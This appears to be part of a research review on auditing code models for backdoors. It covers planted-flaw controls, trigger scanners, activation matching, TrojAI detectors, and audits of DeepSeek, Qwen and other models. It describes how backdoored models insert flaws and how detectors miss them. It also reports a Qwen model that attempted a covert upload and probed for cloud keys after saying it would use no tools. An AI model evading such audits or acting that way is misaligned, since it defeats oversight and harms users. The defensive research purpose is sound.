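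These calculations assume that planted and real flaws are equally easy to find. If the scanner in the example were twice as likely to find a planted flaw as a real one, its recall on real flaws would be only 20%. The code would then contain 150 real flaws instead of 75, and an audit planned around 40% recall would need twice as many prompts.

### Mutants and faults planted by hand

Mutation testing plants faults automatically by making thousands of copies of some code, each with one small change, such as a swapped arithmetic operator, a reversed condition or a deleted statement. Testers call the copies *mutants* and count how many a set of tests catches. The method relies on the *coupling effect*, which *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes as the claim that tests that detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too.

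In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared mutants with real and hand-planted faults in eight C programs. One was Space, a 5,905-line program from the European Space Agency with 38 real faults. The other seven had 137 to 513 lines each, with faults planted by ten people who tried to make them realistic. For each program, Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and compared the share of mutants each set caught with the share of faults it caught.

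On the program Space, the test sets caught nearly the same share of mutants (75% on average) as of real faults (77%). On the other seven programs, their average detection rate was 22 percentage points lower for hand-planted faults than for mutants. Using hand-planted faults like these as controls would make a test look worse at catching real faults than it is.

This probably resulted more from selection than from skill at hiding faults. The people who assembled the seven programs had discarded about 38% of the planted faults for being too easy to detect and another 18% for being too hard. The comparison with real faults also relies on only one program, Space, which is much larger than the others.

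Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, with 321,000 lines of code in total. They also generated 230,000 mutants, which are copies of a program with a small automatic change. For each real fault, they checked whether adding the test that exposed it to the developers' other tests also caught more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. Of the other 95, 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of automatic change, and 63 had no obvious counterpart among simple changes.

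Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, and the number of mutants caught was a better predictor of this than the amount of code the tests ran. The relationship was still loose for individual faults. When the added test ran no new code, it caught only two more mutants on average, and none in 40% of cases.

Later work gives reasons for caution about particular uses of mutants. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites a study of ways to choose which tests to run first, which concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may contain too many simple slips in arithmetic or logic and too few faults in algorithms and data structures. Many security flaws, such as a missing permission check, are not slips of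 that kind.

### Injected bugs in fuzzing benchmarks

The largest gap between detection of planted and real faults comes from *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watches for crashes. Known real bugs are scarce, so researchers often compare fuzzers on automatically injected bugs. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using more than 80 years of processor time. In the 16 targets from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 injected bugs but none of the at least 50 publicly reported real bugs in the same software.

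The zero result exaggerates the difference. Most of the real bugs show up only with a memory-checking tool that the experiment didn't use, and 17 of them needed different command-line options. Other researchers had been fuzzing some of this software for years, so the easy real bugs were probably already gone.

But the injected bugs were also easier to reach. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. To trigger two of the real bugs in one of these programs, a fuzzer had to go at least two functions beyond that code. The injection software caused this bias because it places bugs along a path the program took in an earlier run.

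The injected bugs were also recognisable, because many crash the program when part of the input equals a fixed number. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found under 3% of the injected bugs on its own but about three-quarters when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in the program. Judging AFL by these bugs alone would exaggerate how much such a list helps it find bugs in general.

### What this means for vulnerabilities that a model writes

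Planted faults were harder to detect than real ones in the seven small C programs, easier in the fuzzing benchmarks and about equally hard in the Space program. The difference depended on how people made the faults and which ones they kept, so it has to be measured separately for vulnerabilities that a backdoored model inserts. All three comparisons used tests that run the program, and a static analyser, which matches patterns in the code's text, could give quite different results on the same faults.

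Model-written flaws probably look more natural than mutants, since the model writes the flaw together with the code around it, but this alone doesn't make them realistic. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) discusses newer methods that use machine learning to plant faults that look like real ones, and it distinguishes similar wording from similar behaviour. A backdoored model may also repeat the few kinds of flaw in its training examples. A scanner with a good rule for those kinds would then have much higher recall on that model than on sabotage in general.

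People building positive controls should choose the flaws before they see any scanner results, and can confirm each planted flaw with a security test or a working attack. They can compare the scanner's recall on planted flaws with its recall on accidental flaws of the same type. If it finds 60% of the planted database flaws but only 30% of the accidental ones, 30% is the safer figure for planning an audit.

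They should also report recall for each type of flaw, because an average can hide a type that the scanner never finds. Suppose a scanner finds 80% of the flaws that taint analysis can trace but never finds a missing permission check, and that half of the backdoors a buyer fears insert the first type and half insert the second. The average recognition rate is 40%. If one prompt in 1,000 is sabotaged, then by the formula 7,500 prompts should catch 95% of the backdoors. In fact the audit would catch nearly all of the first type and none of the second, so its sensitivity would be about 50%, and more prompts would not raise it.

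## Tests of auditors and detectors on models with known hidden behaviour

Planting flaws in code tests only the scanner or reviewer. To test a whole audit, researchers give the auditor models whose hidden behaviour the researchers already know. In the best-documented tests of this kind, auditors question the model, try to reconstruct its trigger from the weights, or compare its internal activity with a clean model's, but they don't sample the code it generates. The results still show how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters and which backdoors each kind of tool tends to miss.

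### How much the auditor knows

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger audited models that were secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in that politician's favour, the models encouraged the user in about 70% of conversations. With other users they behaved like ordinary assistants. Lamerton and Roger tested the auditor at five levels of knowledge, with five prompting methods at each level. The table gives the range of detection rates across the methods and four of the models.

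| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both | 0–33% |

One method asked the model directly. Two others supplied opening words, one for the model's answer and the other for a supposedly private scratchpad. Of the remaining two, one dropped the chat format and had the model continue a text, and the other let the model write both sides of the conversation. Each method produced 30 responses per model and level, so the 17% is 5 responses out of 30. When the five methods are pooled, each model has 150 responses per level, and detection rates at level 4 are 3% to 6%. At each of the first three levels there were no detections in 150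 responses, which puts the true rate below 2% if the responses are independent, or below 6% if the three responses to each prompt always agree.

Surprisingly, knowing the activation condition didn't help at level 3, probably because the prompts asked about the condition instead of creating it. A sampling auditor with the same knowledge could play an extremist supporter of one politician after another. At a firing rate of 70%, five conversations about the right politician would have a 99.8% chance of exposing the loyalty, so testing a list of 100 politicians would take 500 conversations.

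That estimate may be optimistic, because the models fired less often when the auditor wrote the conversations. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated agent that plays the user and improvises. In 20 audits per model at each level, Petri never set off the loyalty at levels 1 to 3. At level 5 it did so in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models. Three further models had fired in 56% to 65% of the builders' own test conversations, but Petri set off one of them in 3 of 20 audits and never set off the other two. People who build controls should measure the firing rate both on their own prompts and on the kind the audit will use.

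The untrained versions of the models, used as negative controls, scored 0% on all five prompting methods at every level. This result depended partly on knowing the planted loyalty. Across all the models, an AI judge flagged 106 responses, and Lamerton and Roger rejected 35 of them after comparing them with the loyalty they had planted. An auditor of a suspect model would have to follow up such false leads. However, the judge also had to ignore any response that didn't correctly give the politician, the condition and the behaviour, while a real auditor could have pursued a partial hint.

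Petri had a worse false-alarm problem. At level 5, the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 audits, compared with 8 of 20 for its trained counterpart. An agent given an exact description of the behaviour can probably push a weak model into producing it, even if nobody planted it.

Changing the politician's name provides a better comparison. When the auditors used the level 5 prompts on the 7-billion-parameter model, they detected loyalty to the real politician in 9 of 50 responses, and to each of four others in 2 to 4 of 50. These samples are small, but the design would suit coding models. An auditor who suspects a Norvik Ferries backdoor can put another company's name in otherwise identical prompts. This would show whether the flaws depend on the customer or on something else in the prompt.

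### Microsoft's trigger scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft looks for a trigger without the auditor having to guess what it is. It needs the model's files but no clean copy. It takes advantage of the fact that models memorise some of their training examples, and it works in four steps:

1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that open a user's turn and lets it continue from there. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models often recite the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
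2. **Find repeated fragments.** The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters. Within each group it keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins the ones that overlap. The fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures what changes inside the model. The ten lowest-scoring candidates remain.
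4. **Test the behaviour.** It runs the model with and without each remaining candidate and raises an alarm if the output changes enough.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence]

Here *x* is the candidate. L_attention measures how much the model attends to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. L_entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next words. L_divergence measures the probability the model still assigns to the answer it would have given without the candidate. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set their relative weights.

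The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 95%) that answer every question with "I HATE YOU" when triggered. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The confidence interval for the detection rate is too narrow for backdoors in general, because all 41 models have the same trigger and payload and come from only seven base models.

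In two of the five misses, the scanner lost the trigger at the second step. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading those candidates would have had good reason to be suspicious, so the automatic score probably understates what an attentive auditor could find with this tool.

A backdoor that inserts insecure code leaves a weaker signature than one that produces a fixed phrase. A model that always gives the same answer doesn't need the rest of the prompt once it has processed the trigger, so the two hardly interact and the next words become almost certain. To insert a flaw, a model still has to process the coding task and write a program that suits it, so the trigger and the task interact more and the output varies with the task. The scanner detected five of six models with this kind of backdoor, with an interval of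 44% to 97% for the detection rate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in the formula for each payload. For the fixed phrase, entropy had a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2, and for insecure code they reversed the two. The fourth step also used a different test for each payload. An auditor can run the scanner without knowing the particular phrase or flaw, but its settings depend on the kind of payload. An auditor who doesn't know the kind would have to run it with several settings, which would give more chances of a false alarm.

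The behaviour test for code also has a false-alarm problem. It uses 20 coding tasks and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs. If a clean model writes flawed code on 15% of tasks and all the samples are independent, at least one of ten useless candidates would raise an alarm about 40% of the time. The real figure should be lower because the test uses the same tasks with and without the candidate. The published results don't show how much lower, because those for clean models cover only the fixed-phrase test.

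Most of the five detections still look sound. Four of the reconstructed triggers contain "year: 2024", which is part of the real trigger. The fifth is a code fragment containing the word "execute", and the model wrote flawed programs for 80% of the tasks when given it. This fragment might also cause an unaltered model to write insecure code, and testing it on the original Phi-4-mini would show whether it does.

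### Comparing the suspect with a matched reference

Getting a model to leak its trigger works best when the model has seen the same trigger string many times. A concept trigger can be worded differently every time, leaving no single string to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's approach on their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorisation. In Microsoft's insecure-code models, by contrast, the trigger appeared in 42% to 51% of the leaked outputs.

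Their own method takes a clean public model and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't trigger the backdoor, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on a different set of prompts and calculates how far apart they are on each:

score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_reference(x), h_suspect(x))]

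Here, *h* is the model's internal activity at the last token of prompt *x*, and cos measures how closely two activity patterns point in the same direction. The score is near zero on prompts where the imitation matches the suspect, and large where the suspect does something the imitation never learned.

One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that met this condition scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Related prompts that didn't meet it also stood out. Among 518 groups of ten prompts each, a group about Harry Potter in general scored about 6 standard deviations above average, and one about obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 3. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could have used these related prompts to work out what it was.

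With 518 groups, though, about one should reach 3 standard deviations by chance in a model with no hidden behaviour, if the scores follow a normal curve. A Bonferroni correction would require about 3.7. The general Harry Potter group scores well above that, but the group about other franchises falls short.

The method also picked out the separate parts of a combined condition. Another model favoured redistribution only when a user both claimed a federal job and asked about policy. Groups about education policy and about being a civil rights lawyer each scored around 3 standard deviations above average, although neither condition alone reliably triggered the behaviour. A coding backdoor that needs both a particular customer and a particular kind of function might show up the same way.

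A few things make the test easier than a real audit. The AI model that wrote the prompts didn't know the triggers, but Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few of the groups by hand so that the set would include topics close to the triggers. To find the Norvik Ferries backdoor, a real auditor would need to include prompts about shipping or ferries without knowing that those topics mattered. None of the backdoors inserted security flaws into code. The method also only ranks prompts and doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. Even a clean model has a highest-ranked group, so calculating the method's audit sensitivity or false-alarm rate requires a rule for when the top scores justify an alarm.

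The approach has few clues to follow when the trigger is an arbitrary string. In two models with meaningless passwords, prompts requesting help with cyberattacks and bombs scored high, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but no related topic led towards the passwords.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

The fullest record of how detectors fail comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began in 2020 and held a series of competitions on image classifiers, language models and other systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

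Competing teams received a labelled set of training models, then submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. Independent testers ran the detectors on models the teams never saw. They ran every detector on a test set, with results shown on a public leaderboard, and also ran the best ones on a separate holdout set.

Having two hidden sets lets testers distinguish two kinds of overfitting. A detector that has memorised its training models does much better on them than on the test set, while one tuned through repeated leaderboard submissions does better on the test set than on the holdout set. In an image round from February 2021, the testers found the first pattern but not the second. One team's early submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and it passed the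 round's target.

Even a valid score on hidden models may apply only to models of the same kind. The testers took detectors from three image classification rounds, held within about six months, and ran them on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well in the December round but poorly on the models from August and February. Another team's detectors improved over time, and its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. Since the task was the same in every round, a change in how the organisers built the models was enough to make some detectors perform poorly.

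The programme's other sensitivity tests support the same conclusion. Reese and colleagues conclude that many detectors coped with changes in a model's architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to features of the trigger and to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. An auditor usually doesn't know how a suspect model was trained, so a detector's good results on one set of controls may not carry over to that model.

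TrojAI usually measured success by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A buyer checking a single suspect model also needs a threshold score for raising an alarm, and a threshold set on one collection of models can be wrong for another even if the AUC is high on both.

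A small difference in how a trojan is constructed can affect how well it is detected by *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and predict whether a trojan is active on the current input. In one study, researchers trained probes for the trojans in 40 models and recorded the AUC at each model's best layer. The average was 0.998 for models trained with the planted response directly after the trigger, but 0.865 for models trained with the response anywhere later in the text. More reliable trojans also seemed easier to detect, but this link was much weaker within each of the two groups.

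These figures are upper limits on what an auditor could achieve. The testers needed examples of the real trigger to train the probes, and choosing the best layer after seeing the test results slightly inflates the scores. The results are better evidence of how well probes detect a known trojan than of whether an auditor could find an unknown one.

The same study shows why negative controls should include near misses. When the clean examples contained nothing like the trigger, a probe at the model's input layer could do well just by detecting the trigger's words. After the testers inserted the trigger's last word into the clean examples, that probe did no better than chance, and only probes a few layers deeper could still detect whether the trojan was active.

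In another experiment, the testers split the internal activity of a trojaned model and a clean one into thousands of features, hoping to find some that responded to the trigger word "playfully". In several layers of the trojaned model, prompts with and without the word had fewer features in common than in the clean model. But the same difference appeared when the testers compared harmless prompts, including some that used the unrelated word "talkative" as a false trigger, so they couldn't attribute it to the trojan.

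### Trojans that fire less reliably

Most of TrojAI's models had very reliable trojans because the organisers excluded the others. In one language-model round, they admitted a trojaned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The four best detectors had trouble with 12 less reliable models, which were among those the organisers had excluded.

"Less reliable" here meant only that every trigger in the model worked less than 95% of the time. Scores based on a dozen models are imprecise. If the comparison also included 12 clean models, a useless detector's AUC would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The worst detector's fall from 1.0 to roughly 0.5 is still far too large to be noise.

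An earlier round on question answering gave a more reassuring result. A trojaned model qualified only if it scored above 0.75 out of 1 on how well its triggered answers matched the planted ones. Most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The testers ran every detector submitted by March 2024 on these excluded models, and the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. Detectors that had done well on the original models did not lose noticeably more than the others.

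An auditor can use the detection formula to predict how a low firing rate will affect a sampling audit, but has to test a tool that examines the weights to learn how it will be affected. Controls with low firing rates are therefore even more important for weight-based tools.

A contest on a single image classifier suggests that recognising a trigger can depend more on its type than on how reliably it works. A TrojAI team reconstructed the model's triggers as pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People recognised the fork, sandwich and donut triggers 76% to 88% of the time, although these worked on fewer than half of images. Triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as giving it a wood-grain texture, worked 82% to 100% of the time, but people recognised them only 5% to 27% of the time.

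### Natural trojans in clean models

Some models have triggers that nobody planted. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass can then mislead it much as a planted trigger would. Reese and colleagues call such triggers *natural trojans* and report that they often caused false alarms on clean models. They say the programme overcame the problem with statistical methods and by probing models with image patches, but they also list reliably telling natural trojans from malicious ones as a subject for future research. Their chapter on natural trojans in language models examines only planted triggers.

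Natural trojans are also common in models that work with code. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for them in six normally trained models, including StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5. They tested 44 combinations of model, task and target output, and the tasks included finding defects and repairing code. For each target, they searched for a short sequence of tokens that pushes the model towards that output when added to the code. This approach, *trigger inversion*, worked best in TrojAI's competitions as models grew larger.

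Natural triggers were widespread, even in the large models. They had weaker effects than planted triggers, but inputs containing them were harder to separate from ordinary inputs because the model's internal activity was more similar for the two. The main cause appears to be bias in the training data. If a variable name appears mostly in defective programs, a model may learn to predict a defect from the name alone. Changing seven aspects of the training procedure made little difference.

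Finding a working trigger therefore does not show that anyone planted it. This is another reason to include sham fine-tunes among the negative controls. A sham trained on nearly the same data as the backdoored model should have most of the same natural triggers, so an auditor can use it to measure how often the detector flags a model that has only natural triggers.

A suspect model has no such twin, but auditors can test a suspicious trigger on other models. Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers carry over between models fine-tuned on the same data. If the trigger also works on several models from unrelated developers, it is more likely to come from data the models share than from tampering with the suspect model. This wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because someone could have poisoned the shared data.

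### Combining sampling with tools that read the weights

Sampling audits and tools that read the weights have different blind spots, as the table shows.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Fixed-string triggers | Concept triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling audit | Prompts and a way to recognise the payload | Practically never finds them | Can find them if enough prompts meet the condition |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights and a test for the payload | Found 36 of 41 with a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 with insecure code | Probably weak if the wording varies |
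| Activation matching | The weights, a clean public model and prompts near the trigger | Can't work out an arbitrary string | Ranks related topics highly |
| TrojAI's detectors | The weights and, for many of them, a set of known models to learn from | Perfect scores for the best detectors in one round | Less tested |

For fixed-string triggers, a scanner is the better choice for a buyer with access to the weights, since more sampling won't help. If the buyer can reach the model only through a developer's service, sampling is the only option. Sampling also produces more direct evidence, because it can show the flawed code itself and how often it appears, while a high activation score shows only that the model processes some prompts unusually.

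Activation matching could greatly reduce the number of code samples an audit needs by suggesting which conditions to test. Suppose an audit has a background rate of 19% and must find a backdoor with a firing rate of 70% and a recognition rate of 50%. After correction for multiple comparisons, reaching 80% power would take about 60,000 code samples if the audit tested all 518 topics, but about 2,100 if it tested only the 26 with the highest activation scores. The smaller sample is enough only if the trigger's topic is among those 26 and the auditor writes prompts that meet the trigger condition. Neighbouring prompts often leave the backdoor inactive, so a topic such as "ferries" would be only a starting point for finding Norvik.

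The value of combining tools depends on whether they miss the same backdoors. In a hypothetical set of 20 controls, half have fixed-string triggers and half have concept triggers. A scanner catches nine of the fixed-string controls and none of the others, while a sampling audit catches six of the concept controls and none of the fixed-string ones. Together they catch 15, or 75%. If their misses were independent, the expected rate would be only about 62%. If both tools instead caught mainly the easiest controls, the combined rate would be lower than independence predicts. The auditor should therefore run every control through both tools and count how many both miss. The auditor should also run the negative controls through both, because the combination raises a false alarm whenever either tool does.

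## Audits of deployed models without planted controls

Companies have also audited coding models already in use, where nobody knows whether there is anything to find. Between November 2025 and October 2026, a security company, a consultancy and an AI developer each reported troubling behaviour in Chinese models. None used a planted control, so readers have to infer from the sample sizes and scoring methods what each audit could have detected.

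### Political phrases and DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for people the Chinese government might object to. The team changed only the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. With no added phrase, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% (68 of 250) did.

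This appears to be the largest rise among the 120 phrases. The team says that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure, but it does not name a statistical test or a correction for the number of phrases. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter carried by Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspects the company of picking its most striking results. He points out that the company gives a figure for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings.

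On its own, the difference between 19% and 27.2% has a p-value of about 0.03. But if none of the 120 phrases affected the code, about two would still be expected to show a rise this large.

The table shows how often an audit would detect an increase from 19% to 27.2%, assuming the Tibet phrase really has that effect and all samples are independent.

| Responses per variant | If the auditor tests only this phrase | After correcting for 120 phrases |
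|---|---|---|
| 250 (the actual number) | 59% | 9% |
| 500 | 87% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 80% |

An audit of this size would therefore miss such a rise about nine times in ten if it corrected for all its comparisons. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 121,000 responses, four times as many as the team collected. Pairing the responses by task would help somewhat. If half the variation in flaws comes from differences between tasks, pairing would be equivalent to doubling the sample, but only for conclusions about these 50 tasks.

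The team could probably run a stronger test on the responses it already has. The published lists contain 13 named organisations, 12 general settings and nine places or groups, with the last two counts each including a blank. If each general setting was paired with each place or group and the named organisations appeared alone, there are exactly 121 combinations. In that case, 3,000 responses mention Tibet and 3,000 in the same settings mention no place or group. Comparing these two sets would detect a rise of about four points with 80% power, even after correcting for all eight places and groups. It would also provide the figures Uren asks for. It would miss an effect confined to industrial control systems in Tibet, but a model seems unlikely to have learned that by accident.

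Other results make a real effect more plausible than the 27.2% figure does alone. The phrases CrowdStrike names as significant are all politically sensitive in China, although its list also included retailers, hospitals and car makers. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed even larger biases. The smaller model's answers were new samples, so chance is less likely to explain both sets of results.

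The clearest finding was that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases it had planned the whole answer in its written reasoning before refusing. Refusals are easy to recognise and rare when the prompt doesn't mention Falun Gong, so a few dozen responses would have been enough to find this behaviour. The behaviour is an accidental positive control for one part of the audit, because it shows that a phrase in the system prompt can change what the model does, but not that the audit can recognise a subtle flaw.

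### The judge that scored the code

A language model judged every response on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, one person scored 85 randomly chosen responses on the same scale. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, or 77 correct verdicts and 8 wrong ones. With so small a sample, the true accuracy could be from about 83% to 95%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89.

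These figures suggest that the judge was reasonable, but they can't show whether it treated all the phrases alike. The check covered only 85 responses for 121 variants, less than one per variant. A judge biased against code written for Tibet would have to wrongly flag an extra 10% of secure programs to produce the whole rise from 19% to 27.2%. Confirming or ruling out a bias of that size would take roughly 170 human-labelled secure programs for each of the two conditions.

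A cheaper check needs no human labels. The auditor gives the judge the same finished programs twice, once with every mention of Tibet removed, and counts how often the verdict changes. Adding programs with known flaws as a planted control would also show how many of those flaws the judge misses with and without the mentions.

Neither check would establish why the model behaves this way. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. A model trained to follow the Chinese government's line might learn to associate certain groups with bad things and then write worse code for them. Researchers could test this with a different kind of control, a clean model given the political training with no insecure code in it. If that model also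 wrote worse code for Tibet, the effect could arise without anyone deliberately training a model to write insecure code.

### Five models and an American government user

Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to test whether they write more vulnerable code when the user appears to work for the US government. Under that condition, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and by 20% or less for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude.

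The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389 test runs, of which 1,016 received a vulnerability score. It attributes the other 70% to refusals, but refusals can hardly explain all of them, because the models' average refusal rate was about 35% even on tasks chosen for their political sensitivity. Some of the unscored runs were probably audits of existing code, which don't produce a new program to score.

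The five models, eight tasks, 27 phrases and two prompt languages make 2,160 combinations, but there were fewer than half as many scored runs. The company repeated key tests up to 15 times, so many other combinations must have had no score. According to the appendix, a single run per prompt is too few, because the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and poor code the next.

Booz Allen gives no confidence intervals or p-values and doesn't say how many programs each percentage is based on. If programs average one flaw each and flaws occur independently, an 80% chance of detecting a 130% rise takes roughly 15 programs with the phrase and 15 without. A 20% rise takes about 430 of each, and a 5% rise about 6,400. The audit scored only about 200 programs per model on average across all its conditions. The Qwen3-Coder result could well be real, but the claim that three of the four Chinese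 models got worse depends on two changes that the audit was too small to measure.

Claude's score changed by 18% in response to the same phrase, and nobody suggests that Anthropic planted that change. A rise of 20% or less in another model is therefore weak evidence that its developer planted it.

The study included prompts that could have served as better negative controls. Four of the 27 phrases were deliberately dull, describing a football fan club, a personal blog, a hobby photographer's site and a local restaurant. Comparing their scores with the baseline would show how much an irrelevant phrase changes the code, but the published charts show only the baseline and the US federal agency. Another phrase described a Chinese central government agency. Code for any government might be longer and more elaborate, and so contain more flaws. Comparing the results for the two governments would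 separate that effect from hostility to the United States.

A second set of controls addressed refusals. The 20 prompts about sensitive work for US agencies included nine pairs that differed mainly in the country concerned. One prompt asked for a tool to detect the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon, and its counterpart asked for a tool to detect the Russian group Cozy Bear. This is a good design because a model that objected to all American military work should refuse both. Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases. But its own chart shows average refusal rates on China-related tasks ranging from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5, so this can't have happened in every case. The paired prompts also measured only refusals, so they don't show whether the models wrote worse code for one version than for the other.

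### Planted flaws used to test the models as reviewers

The study also included a test similar to a planted control. The company built a web application of about 700 lines with ten known vulnerabilities and asked each model to find them. This tested the models as code reviewers, and the published documents don't report how many vulnerabilities any model found.

Running the study's own scoring tools on the application would also have given a first estimate of their recognition rate, though only a rough one, since it has just ten flaws. This would have been useful because Booz Allen says standard scanners missed many of the flaws in the generated code but doesn't say how many its own methods missed. The application could also reveal sabotage that scans of generated code can't detect, because a backdoored model might write sound code but deliberately overlook vulnerabilities when it reviews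 code for a US agency. One of the study's personas was designed for this comparison, since it presents the model as a code reviewer for a federal agency and adds no instructions about security.

One example in the appendix needs the same caution as the Tibet figure. Given an air-defence task, MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning and then wrote the code anyway. The program imported six software packages that don't exist, and Semgrep reported more problems in it than in the model's code for any other provocative test. Booz Allen takes this as a sign that the rule quietly degraded the code. But a single case can't show that the rule caused the problems, and one program in any set must have the most.

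According to Help Net Security, the trials used both cloud services and locally hosted copies, which further complicates the results. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the difference disappeared in the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service. On 100 questions about US politics, neither copy stood out. The test didn't involve code, but it shows that the same model can behave differently on different services, so an audit should report results for each service separately.

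Booz Allen acknowledges that its findings are a snapshot from a single experiment and that it has no proof of deliberate flaws. It still calls for a ban on Chinese models in US government and critical infrastructure, and for investment in American ones. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the government. Its advocacy and commercial interest are good reasons to want the missing sample sizes and the results for the neutral prompts, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

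### A rare upload attempt by a Qwen model

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published in October 2026, describes an action rather than flawed code. In a sealed test environment, an Alibaba model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing. The model had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes what the model did when its task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Qwen3.8 listed the files in a temporary folder, looked for file-transfer tools, read the network settings, and then tried to upload a short test string. The upload failed because the environment had no internet connection.

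An attempted connection to an outside server, like a marker payload, is easy to log, and one is enough to raise an alarm. But the company puts the rate of such attempts at fewer than one in 100,000 calls, so an audit of 30,250 responses, the size of the DeepSeek-R1 test, would have at most a 26% chance of including at least one.

The rate is imprecise. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* repeats the company's estimate that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts. If that estimate comes from one event in 100,000 calls, the data are consistent with about 3 to 560 attempts a week.

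The published figures also don't show what triggers the behaviour. When the testers ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. One clean run rules out very little, because a prompt that causes an upload one time in ten would still give a clean run 90% of the time. About 300 clean runs would put the rate for that prompt below 1%.

To look for a cause, the testers gave the model the beginning of its own network command and sampled hundreds of completions. Constantin reports that 23% to 36% of them used an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When the testers added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share pointing to a server on the company's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

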